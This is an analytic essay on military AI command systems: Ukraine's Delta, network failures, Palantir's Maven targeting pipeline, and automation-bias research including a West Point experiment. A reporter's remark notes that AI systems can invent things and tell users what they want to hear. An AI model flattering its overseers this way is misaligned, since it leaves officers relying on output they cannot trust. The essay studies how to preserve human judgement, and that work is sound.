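Delta began in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map made by members of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian drone reconnaissance group. It had about 50 registered users when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*. Russian troops were advancing towards buildings that held sensitive data, so the team moved Delta's data to cloud servers abroad. Within a month it had thousands of users, and about 800 drone crews were using it to coordinate their work. The defence minister did not authorise it for every level of the armed forces until August 2025.

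TechRadar cites a BBC figure of more than 200,000 Delta users, while the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, summarising a 2026 investigation by France's *Le Monde*, gives about 250,000. Ukrainian soldiers told *Le Monde* that neighbouring units now see the same information at the same time, which has closed gaps between them that Russian troops used to exploit. In June 2026 alone, users recorded more than 200,000 drone strikes in the system. That total shows that the forces depend heavily on Delta, but it doesn't measure how accurate the system's information was.

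Other countries also want Delta. In November 2026 Germany became the first to sign a letter of intent to use the system and help develop it. The two governments still have to agree on the practical, technical and legal terms, according to *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Germany will not receive Ukrainian combat data. In *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026), Serhii Zahriichuk, the chief technology officer of the centre that develops Delta, says he expects early foreign users to test the system before they rely on it.

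### What the centre keeps and what a unit can carry

The German arrangement shows that an army can share its software but keep its data to itself, a distinction the word "cloud" tends to blur. An army can also centralise some parts of a system and copy others to units in the field. The table gives a typical division and what changes when a unit loses contact.

| Part of the system | At the centre | At the edge | After the link fails |
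|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The merged records of all units | A copy for the local area, and whatever the unit's own sensors detect | The copy grows old and lacks other units' reports |
| Models | Training, and the largest versions | Smaller trained copies | The copies still run, but nobody at the centre can correct them |
| Software updates | Writing, testing and release | The last version that the unit installed | Known faults remain |
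| Permissions | Accounts, access rights and limits on authority | Stored passwords and authority that a commander has already delegated | The unit does not learn that someone has changed or withdrawn a permission |

Training an AI model takes large amounts of data and computing, but the finished model may be small enough to run at the edge. The Beijing scholars Jia and Wang cite an American air-combat program that beat experienced pilots in simulators and could run on a $35 computer. They also point out that engineers can copy a trained program into every aircraft, whereas an air force must train each pilot separately.

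Data are harder to move onto a drone than programs are. A drone can carry a program that recognises trucks, but it can't receive a report that a neighbouring unit files after the link fails. A cut-off unit may therefore identify what is in front of it as well as ever, but not know that friendly troops have just entered the wood behind.

### Broken links and old positions

Suppose a strike request travels from a drone to a ground station, then to a satellite, a data centre, the major who approves strikes, and finally a rocket battery. Each of these five links works 95 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others. The request gets through only if all five are working at once, so its chance of getting through is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Although each link is down only 5 per cent of the time, the whole path is down about 23 per cent of the time, or more than five hours a day.

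If each of the five links had an equally reliable spare that failed independently, a link and its spare would both be down only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the whole path would work almost 99 per cent of the time. But the failures may not be independent, because a jammer can block the main radio and the spare together, and two satellite services may use the same ground station. Links are also more likely to fail during an attack, so their average reliability over a quiet month is a poor guide to how they will perform then. Military Embedded Systems warns that links which work perfectly in training may fail completely when an enemy jams radio frequencies or cuts cables.

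A slow link can mislead people more than a broken one, because the screen still looks normal. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers 2.5 km in three minutes, so if its marker is three minutes old, it could be anywhere the roads allow within 2.5 km. Much shorter delays matter near civilians. The truck in the invented strike request stood 180 metres from a clinic, which it could reach in 13 seconds at that speed. Small delays also add up as the drone compresses the video, the network queues it, the model analyses it and the major finishes reading another request. She can allow for the delay if her screen shows when the drone last detected the truck. Without that time, she may mistake an old position for a current one, or a frozen video of a moving truck for live video of a parked one.

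Both problems affect oversight because a rule that a person must approve every strike works only if the request can reach that person and the answer can come back in time. Someone has to decide in advance what a cut-off unit will do when that isn't possible.

Suppose the major loses contact just after the request arrives, while a lieutenant near the village can still see the drone's video. If his orders are to wait, the decision stays with the major, who has the authority and fuller information, but the truck may drive off and fire again. If his orders let him decide alone, she must have already delegated the authority to him, and he needs a recent copy of the no-strike list. He may know the village better than she does, but he can't see the radar report that linked the truck to earlier rocket fire. If the software is allowed to act, it will be faster than either of them, but the drone and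 its rockets will then be an autonomous weapon system, with no person checking whether the supposed rocket launcher is actually a drilling rig.

None of these answers suits every case. A battery under missile attack can't wait for a satellite link to recover, but a parked truck can often be left for an hour with little harm. Leaving the matter open is usually a mistake, because programmers must give a drone some instruction for when its connection drops, and a contractor will choose that instruction if commanders don't.

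### Errors that reach everyone at once

Even when the link works, a mistake in the shared data can spread to every unit that uses it. When each brigade kept its own records, a mistake usually stayed within that brigade, and a disagreement between two maps might prompt someone to telephone and ask. Units that share a source have fewer such disagreements, so mistakes may be harder to notice.

Delta's early map let personnel record Russian positions without enough checking, and false entries accumulated until commanders could not easily tell which vehicles on the map were real. Outdated entries do similar damage. If a clinic has moved and nobody has corrected the shared no-strike list, every headquarters will protect the empty building instead of the new clinic.

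Organizations usually resolve conflicting records by making one of them official. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the chief information officer of the US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, said the agency wants a "single authoritative source of data" so that staff no longer have to search several systems. This is sensible for spare parts, where contradictory stock counts are no use to anyone. But it also leaves no second record that could reveal an error in the official one.

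Shared data can also create false confirmation. An analyst labels a barn as a command post. A model treats the label as evidence and marks the nearby cars as staff vehicles, which leads a second analyst to report a headquarters. The major's screen now shows three seemingly separate findings that all rest on the first analyst's guess. She can catch this only if the system records where each entry came from. Data corrupted by a broken sensor or an enemy spread in the same way.

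Software updates can also spread mistakes. The Army officer responsible for NGC2 says it is entering a phase of "continuous delivery", and Delta's users can send suggestions to its developers at any hour. Frequent updates let an army repair a fault within days, but they could also deliver a new one, such as an error that shifts every grid reference by 300 metres, to all units in one evening. Engineers can reduce the danger by installing an update in a few units first and keeping the old version ready, but this delays urgent repairs and leaves units on different versions for a while. Zahriichuk wants Delta's foreign users to share its source code and receive a full cycle of updates. If these partners did not test each update themselves, one mistake could reach several armies.

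An outage at a commercial provider could stop many services at once, including some whose users did not know they depended on that company. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced orders with all four American cloud providers and listed less dependence on single points of failure among the benefits. For a second provider to take over from a failed one, however, its servers would already need to hold a working copy of the program and current data, and the Navy would have to pay for both. Ukraine protected Delta from missiles and power cuts by using commercial data centres abroad, but this made it dependent on foreign companies and cross-border connections. That was a reasonable choice because Russian troops were approaching its own data centres.

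### Will generals direct platoons?

Mission command is the doctrine of stating the aim and leaving subordinates to choose how to reach it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when battles had become too spread out and too fast for one person to direct. Supporters of centralised command can argue from this history that if generals delegated because they could not see the battle, a general who can watch any drone's video has less reason to delegate. In 1996, Robert Bateman predicted in the American journal *Armor* that mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command".

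Many officers fear that he was right. According to the article, a picture that seems to show everything may tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical action. It quotes a French Army finding that some "centralising digital tools", together with bureaucracy, can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". A general who watches a platoon cross a field may order it to the left without knowing that the ground there is a bog. While he is directing that platoon, he isn't attending to the others or to the reserves that only he can move.

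Matei and Reed admit the temptation but think that AI can strengthen delegation. In their view, good command depends on sending plenty of detail up from the field and only short guidance back down. They cite research that more information improves people's decisions up to a point and worsens them beyond it. Software would organise the incoming data and select what each commander needs. A battalion commander who would otherwise get 40 reports of collapsed bridges might get one message that the main supply route is blocked, with a recommended alternative. They add that software could do the work of many junior staff, and that a smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find and destroy.

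The example of the 40 reports is persuasive, but under this design higher headquarters sees the battle in full detail while the tactical unit sees only a selection, so a captain who doubts an order has less information to support her objection. She may also miss a discarded report that mattered on her road. The quantitative evidence for the design concerns speed. In a simulation by students at the US Military Academy, AI aids shortened the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. The simulation gives no evidence that a general with the same tools would leave decisions to his captains.

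The effect of broken links on command seems a stronger argument for delegation than anything in the software. Officers who have asked permission for every move in training will not start making decisions confidently on the day the satellite connection fails. The Defence Horizon Journal article makes a related point about trust, which an army has to build long before it fights. It recommends adjusting the degree of centralisation as an operation develops, with headquarters taking more control to coordinate a large attack and then handing it back. That is sensible in principle, but it depends on generals giving up control while they can still watch the video, and an army would need rules about when they may intervene.

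### The Chinese argument about central control

Bassler and Noon found that some Chinese theorists hope collaboration between people and machines will greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making, whereas critics of micromanagement fear that AI will encourage such centralisation. Bassler and Noon consider such a system potentially vulnerable because it is so centralised, and they advise the United States to study how to exploit that.

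Politics could push in the same direction. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders might seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal ones. She places this technology far in the future, and reports that PLA researchers themselves see political risk, unreliable models and untrustworthy data as obstacles. A party leader who distrusts a general might still prefer a system that sends orders directly to his units and records whether they obey. The leader would then have to trust the people who maintain the system and those who enter its data.

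Jia and Wang argue that AI favours a more distributed structure. Older armies were organised like a tree, with every branch leading back to a headquarters. Informatized forces are organised as networks, but a few nodes, such as command centres, surveillance aircraft and aircraft carriers, matter far more than the rest. An enemy who destroys enough of them can disable the whole force. Cheap uncrewed units with their own AI would let commanders spread the functions of these nodes across many machines. In a large drone swarm, many drones could sense, process data and attack, so if defenders shot down a third of them, the rest could reorganise and carry on.

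They limit this claim to the tactical and campaign levels. Above those, they expect great powers to keep relying on headquarters, bases, airfields and radar stations, which AI does little to protect. They also expect swarms to make these sites easier to destroy. If they are right, the better central decisions that the Chinese hope for and the American cloud both depend on sites that the next generation of weapons will put at greater risk.

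In the decentralised system they describe, the drones at the front would together act as a cloud server, build a picture of the battle, choose the targets and the method of attack, and carry out the strikes themselves. Such a network could survive the loss of its headquarters but, unlike mission command, would not necessarily give junior officers more authority. Jia and Wang noted in 2020 that swarms still needed decisions from a person in a crewed unit, and that person needs a working link to the swarm.

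## How sensor data becomes an approved target

The Maven Smart System is the main software linking sensors to the officers who approve strikes in the US armed forces. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or in a field such as space, use it. Before a strike request reaches the approving officer, people she may never have met have decided where to point the cameras, what the software should identify as a rocket launcher, and which possible targets she will see first.

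### Two products called Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017 under Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset, as a small team assigned to bring AI into military operations. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the team from day to day. According to Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, Cukor wanted to bypass the traditional separation between intelligence and operations staff and deliver AI directly to the people running operations (interview in Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it.

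In 2022 the Pentagon split its Maven work, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the programs that find objects in images and video. These programs are now known as NGA Maven. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a map-based interface that combines those detections with many other kinds of information, as Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains.

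Published user figures often confuse NGA Maven with the Maven Smart System. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users. His deputy, Markham (2026), told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that it had more than 30,000. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, estimates that the Maven Smart System has about 80,000 users, but it seems to start from Whitworth's figure of 20,000 for NGA Maven.

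A March 2026 memo made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into logistics, supply and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*. Earlier in the year, the U.S. Army was still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

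### From the camera to the yellow box

Suppose Maven processes images of the imaginary truck outside the village, which may be a rocket launcher or a well-drilling rig. Someone has to point a camera at the truck before any software can examine it. Staff decide what the satellites photograph, and drone crews fly where they are ordered, so even the best software will miss a launcher in a valley that nobody photographs.

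The officer sees the images on one map together with other feeds, such as radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly units. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count by Manson that CSIS reports. Cukor recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

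She sees only data from sources that someone has connected to the system. If the local water authority's list of drilling sites isn't among the feeds, the software can't compare the truck with it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed the system, found that it also restricts data by role and clearance. This protects secrets, but it means two officers looking at the same truck may see different evidence.

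Computer-vision programs, trained on images that people have labelled, then search for objects. Cukor's team had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, and NGA later planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Each label is a person's judgement about what something is. If the labelled images include hundreds of launchers but no drilling rigs, the program has not been trained to tell them apart, and an officer looking at its output years later has no way of knowing that.

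The task is also harder than everyday image recognition. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an automated passport check, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, and their owners are trying to hide them. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 0.02 per cent would be 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide.

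When the program finds a match, it draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. Programs of this kind usually give each match a confidence score and discard those below a threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, and their choice determines which matches everyone later in the process sees. Suppose a day's images contain 50 real launchers. At a threshold of 0.6, the program marks 45 of them, along with 255 other vehicles. At 0.9, it marks 30 launchers and 20 other vehicles. The higher threshold removes 235 false alarms but misses 15 more launchers. The truck outside the village scored 0.87, so it would not have become a case at the higher threshold.

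No threshold suits every purpose. A unit under rocket fire may prefer false alarms to missed launchers if it has people to sort through the alarms. The right threshold can also change with the weather. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed a program performing worse as conditions shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because they were exercising alongside the engineers, but a brigade in combat may not have engineers with it.

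The public evidence about these programs concerns speed more than accuracy. In a 2025 talk, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of the year's progress was the programs' speed, and reported that delays had fallen by 80 per cent. Shorter delays do not show that the programs identify objects more accurately. The agency checks its models' reliability through a separate process, and had accredited two models by then.

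### From a detection to a place in the queue

A yellow box is only a detection, which the software and the analysts then compare with other evidence. Whitworth, who has worked in targeting for more than three decades, wants several overlapping sources to support a positive identification. Language models now help with this comparison. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time.

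In the invented case, the software linked the truck to rocket fire two kilometres away and forty minutes earlier. Someone had to decide how close in space and time two events must be for the software to propose such a link. It would propose this one under a limit of three kilometres and one hour, but not if the distance limit were one kilometre.

An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for this check and that the system makes it quick and straightforward. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to trust the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each object. One soldier's experience doesn't show how most analysts work, but the next person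 in the chain would see his clicks as human confirmation.

Once staff nominate the truck, it is ranked against other nominations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Maven helped to prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The ranking rules are not public, but a simplified example shows why they matter. Suppose the software multiplies the military value of each type of target by its confidence in the label, and staff have set the value of tanks at 9 and rocket launchers at 10. A tank with a confidence of 0.98 scores 8.8, and the truck, labelled a launcher with a confidence of 0.87, scores 8.7, so the tank comes first. After a night of heavy rocket fire, a staff officer raises the value of launchers to 12. The truck now scores 10.4 and ranks above the tank, although staff have no new information about it.

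Such a change may be sensible, since the commander wants the rocket fire to stop, but it is also a command decision, made by changing a number in a settings menu. If the major only has time for 100 requests a day, the target ranked 101st is not attacked, even though no one rejected it. The War on the Rocks article calls this a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees.

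### Weapon, legal review and approval

The software next pairs the target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the order again depends on the criteria. A jet with a large bomb might reach the truck in four minutes, while a battery with smaller guided rockets needs nine. The jet comes first if the list is sorted by time, but the battery probably moves ahead if it is sorted by expected harm to the clinic 180 metres away. An officer who reads only the top line would therefore choose a different weapon depending on how the list is sorted.

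Legal advisers and staff who estimate collateral damage then examine the proposal. Maven puts information about civilians and friendly forces on the same map as the target, which is better than having to look for it in several places. But the map can only show what someone has recorded. Staff can't tell from a blank area whether nothing there needs protection or nobody has listed it. The information can also be out of date. Outdated information was reportedly behind a strike that killed at least 175 people at an Iranian school in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

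A lawful strike can still be unwise. The War on the Rocks article explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. It gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander whose death would be lawful but would wreck secret ceasefire talks. Secret talks are unlikely to be in the targeting system, so neither the ranking nor the screen will reflect them, and someone who knows about them has to take part in the decision.

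Finally, the request reaches the major, with the label, the proposed weapon and the reviewers' findings on her screen. She can refuse, but she would find it hard to trace how the request was put together in the few minutes she has. Her approval may also be the last human action before the attack. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company in May 2026, that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet.

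Stanley praises this integration because staff used to work in eight or nine systems, where "humans were literally moving detections left and right". Copying coordinates by hand is slow and leads to errors, as Probasco also notes. But with each transfer, another person saw the case and might have asked why a rocket launcher had a water tank beside it.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that final approval comes too late because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave the human a narrow choice. They also argue that a human check at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They instead propose writing the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and weights that govern everything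 it does. Using mathematics from signal processing, they treat lasting aims and rules as slow signals and reactions to sudden events as fast ones. A weighting function then strengthens or weakens each signal according to the mission and the acceptable risk.

Their diagnosis fits the truck's progress well, and their remedy would at least make someone responsible for numbers such as the value assigned to a launcher. But they give no worked example of turning an order into weights. "Avoid harm to the clinic" might become a minimum distance, a lower rank or an absolute ban, and these would produce different strikes. The weights also can't cover every situation, such as a clinic that moved last week.

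### What the throughput figures count

Reports about Maven contain many large numbers, and most use the word "target" loosely. The table shows whether each number counts detections, nominations, strikes or something else.

| Figure | What it counts | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | Data feeds | US Central Command, 2024 | Manson, in CSIS |
| Millions a day | Detections | NGA Maven, May 2025 | Whitworth |
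| About 1,000 a day, then 5,000 with language models | Targets the system could "process", most plausibly candidates or nominations | Maven Smart System, reported in May 2026 | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | An Army aim, 2024 and 2025 | Probasco; Whitworth |
| About 20 people, against more than 2,000 | Staff | Exercises in 2023 and 2024, against the Iraq War | Probasco |
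| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | Iran, 2026 | CSIS |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Iran, 2026 | Breaking Defense |

Manson's figure of 5,000 a day can hardly be a count of strikes, because the campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. It may also be one official's estimate rather than a measured output. CSIS reports that an unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 may be based on that remark.

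Some retellings overstate the claim of 1,000 targets an hour. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the system already in service can nominate up to 1,000 targets. The title of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* is more careful, using "may". Whitworth said Army leaders were trying to use Maven "to meet a new vision" of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, and that these decisions meant choosing *and dismissing* targets. Probasco had called it a hope the year before. A unit that dismissed 990 candidates in an hour and attacked ten would achieve the vision. Even so, if 20 people divided the work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

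The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco writes that a targeting cell of roughly 20 matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that many consider the most efficient in American military history. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in war, because the corps was firing at practice targets and the comparison does not show whether the smaller cell made more or fewer mistakes.

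The figures from Iran count attacks, but they don't show how much Maven contributed. Stanley said that the operation "leveraged" the system to strike 13,000 targets, which could mean that the software found them or merely that staff tracked them on its map. Manson cautions that the first day's thousand targets may not be due to AI. The War on the Rocks article divides 24 hours by those thousand targets and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This figure is a warning about tempo, but it measures the average interval between targets, which equals the time per decision only if a single team handles them one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each target, and staff may have studied many of the targets long before the war.

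Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth spoke of intelligence "not touched by human hands" and called some of the agency's products "100 percent machine-generated". He was describing a label that shows readers how far machines were involved. It distinguishes between a machine that analysed the image and one that only distributed the result, so the same label can cover very different amounts of automation. The products were intelligence reports, which do not authorise strikes. In the same talk, he said that in work such as targeting, a human may need to double-check a model's output.

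### Minutes per target

Twenty reviewers working eight hours each would have 9.6 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and 1.9 minutes at 5,000. This is an illustration, not a description of a real unit, because the staffing comes from an Army exercise and the rates come from Manson's reporting on the wider system. It is also generous, since it assumes that all 20 people spend the full eight hours reviewing. If an analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer must each look at every target, they would have about 38 seconds each at the higher rate. The unit would need 100 reviewers to keep 9.6 minutes per target at 5,000 a day.

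The armed forces can answer that nobody has to divide the time equally. Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 targets are easy, such as tanks in open desert, and take 30 seconds each. Those targets take 2,250 minutes in total, which leaves 14.7 minutes for each of the other 500, more than each target received at the slower rate. Markham makes this kind of argument when he tells Congress that automated tools do about 30 per cent of the basic analytic work in the agency's regional data centres and free people for harder problems. Stanley adds that people and machines both make mistakes alone but can catch each other's.

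This argument is sound up to a point, because an analyst who has spent the night searching video for trucks is tired and a poor safeguard. But it depends on a reliable way to tell easy cases from hard ones, and the quickest way is to use the software's own confidence score. If the staff treat every score above 0.85 as easy, the truck, a drilling rig that scored 0.87, will get only 30 seconds of review.

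How commanders use the time they save also matters. Markham says that some combatant commands have cut the time needed to detect an object by as much as 80 per cent. Suppose an analyst used to need ten minutes to find an object and five to check it, and the software cuts the search to two minutes. If her workload stays the same, she can spend 13 minutes checking each object instead of five. If her superiors want five times as many objects from the same shift, she has three minutes for each, two to find it and one to check it.

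Checking may also take longer than before. The War on the Rocks article warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. An analyst who found the truck herself already knows why she suspected it, but one who is shown it in a yellow box has to start from the beginning. The article suggests also using AI as a permanent critic that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Such a critic could be useful if it had different data from the system that made the recommendation, but if it relied on the same five-month-old entry for the clinic, it would miss the same error.

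Wartime commanders are under pressure to use the saved time on more targets, and the Pentagon mostly publicises figures on volume. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that during the campaign against Iran, classified use of the Maven Smart System rose by 89 per cent in a month, and peak daily use of its language models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text the models process), rose by 4,425 per cent. The number of nominations that reviewers rejected, and the minutes they spent on the ones they approved, would better show whether they used any of the saved time to judge targets more carefully.

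## How well people check a machine's recommendation

In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). Requiring an officer to approve each strike formally puts a person in control, but it protects people on the ground only if the officer notices when the machine is wrong. Giving the officer more time per target doesn't guarantee that.

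### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, as the major would if she approved a strike on a drilling rig. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who has come to rely on yellow boxes might overlook an ambulance parked beside the truck, because the program marks only weapons.

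Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. If the software has misidentified two drilling rigs as launchers this week, the major may dismiss its next report as well. That launcher may be real, and it could fire again that night.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. This is a stricter measure than an experimenter's count of how often people follow wrong advice. An officer who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 hasn't necessarily shown bias when it is wrong, but she has if the evidence of the error was in front of her and she didn't look at it.

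People can become less careful about checking software as it becomes more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking accurate software rarely turns up an error. An analyst whose software is wrong once in ten cases finds errors throughout the day. If it is wrong once in a thousand, she may check for a whole shift and find nothing, and after a month of such shifts she has little reason to expect the next check to find an error.

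When staff expect a program to be right, they can miss more of its mistakes, which can cancel out much of an improvement in its accuracy. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the staff catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. Its makers then release a version that makes only 20 mistakes in the same 1,000 cases. The staff now expect it to be right and catch only two, so 18 still get through.

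The Army targeter in Katrina Manson's account seems to have gone through this change, starting as a sceptic and ending up clicking "accept, accept, accept". In GZERO Media's summary, Manson adds that the process now moves so fast that people are becoming less able to cross-check. She says the military knows that AI systems can be biased, invent things and tell users what they want to hear, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

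An analyst who accepts almost all of a machine's detections may still be checking them carefully. If 95 of every 100 detections are right, a careful analyst will accept about 95. To find out whether an analyst is checking, a supervisor would have to mix some known false detections in with the real ones and count how many the analyst rejects.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers, responded to a machine's recommendations. The researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under, who had taken the same test in 2022. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

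Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from three features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden.

After a participant answered, a supposed team member usually offered advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one in nine rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

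Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a hidden feature made the answer impossible to verify in some harder rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. The rate of algorithm aversion was about 45 per cent in both groups.

The paper also gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, which are higher than the first pair because they use a different denominator. The 516 trials seem to include every easier round with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher rates come from a statistical model of the 870 trials, from both groups together, in which the AI was wrong. Simple division gives nearly the same rates, 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 out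 of about 258) and 18.0 per cent for the public (143 out of about 796). The model's figures differ slightly because it also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

| What the participants did | Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as the model predicts | Easier trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
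| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | All easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The higher pair of figures is the better guide to how often people will accept a bad recommendation. The lower pair would change if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if people checked its recommendations no better. The cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

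The figure for algorithm aversion probably overstates how many people distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch to it, so a cadet who answered "friendly", heard the AI agree and kept her answer would seem to count as averse. This seems to have happened often. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, cadets left their answers unchanged in 229 of them. Yet they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so many presumably had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias is therefore weak grounds for training officers to trust software more.

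### Why the cadets did better

Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, and Kahn and colleagues think their education may be one reason. West Point teaches all its students about AI and how to make decisions with serious consequences. On a 0-to-1 index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, cadets scored 0.41 and the public scored 0.25. Cadets were also more sceptical that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people. More of them disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27 points.

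But neither the index nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice in a statistical model that controlled for group. The remaining explanations for the difference between the groups are military training in general, the academy's selection of its students, or how seriously they took the test. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

Skill at the task may also have mattered. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

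Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and relying on such a description is sensible when it is accurate. In the experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random, so the description told the cadets nothing about whether the advice was correct. Officers with the same habit would depend heavily on whoever writes the test report for their software.

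The study has other limits. Cadets have not yet served as officers, and matching three features of an aircraft to a guide is much simpler than judging a truck from a short clip, a radar track and an old no-strike list. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey, which typically took 12 minutes. The public took the test three years before the cadets, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task requires no technical knowledge, but people's willingness to believe an AI may still have changed. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, since participants had no chance to correct an answer when no advice came.

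The design also probably made checking easier than it is in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The AI was also wrong about half the time. An army would not knowingly field software that inaccurate, and according to Lyell and Coiera's review, people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

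### A little knowledge of AI

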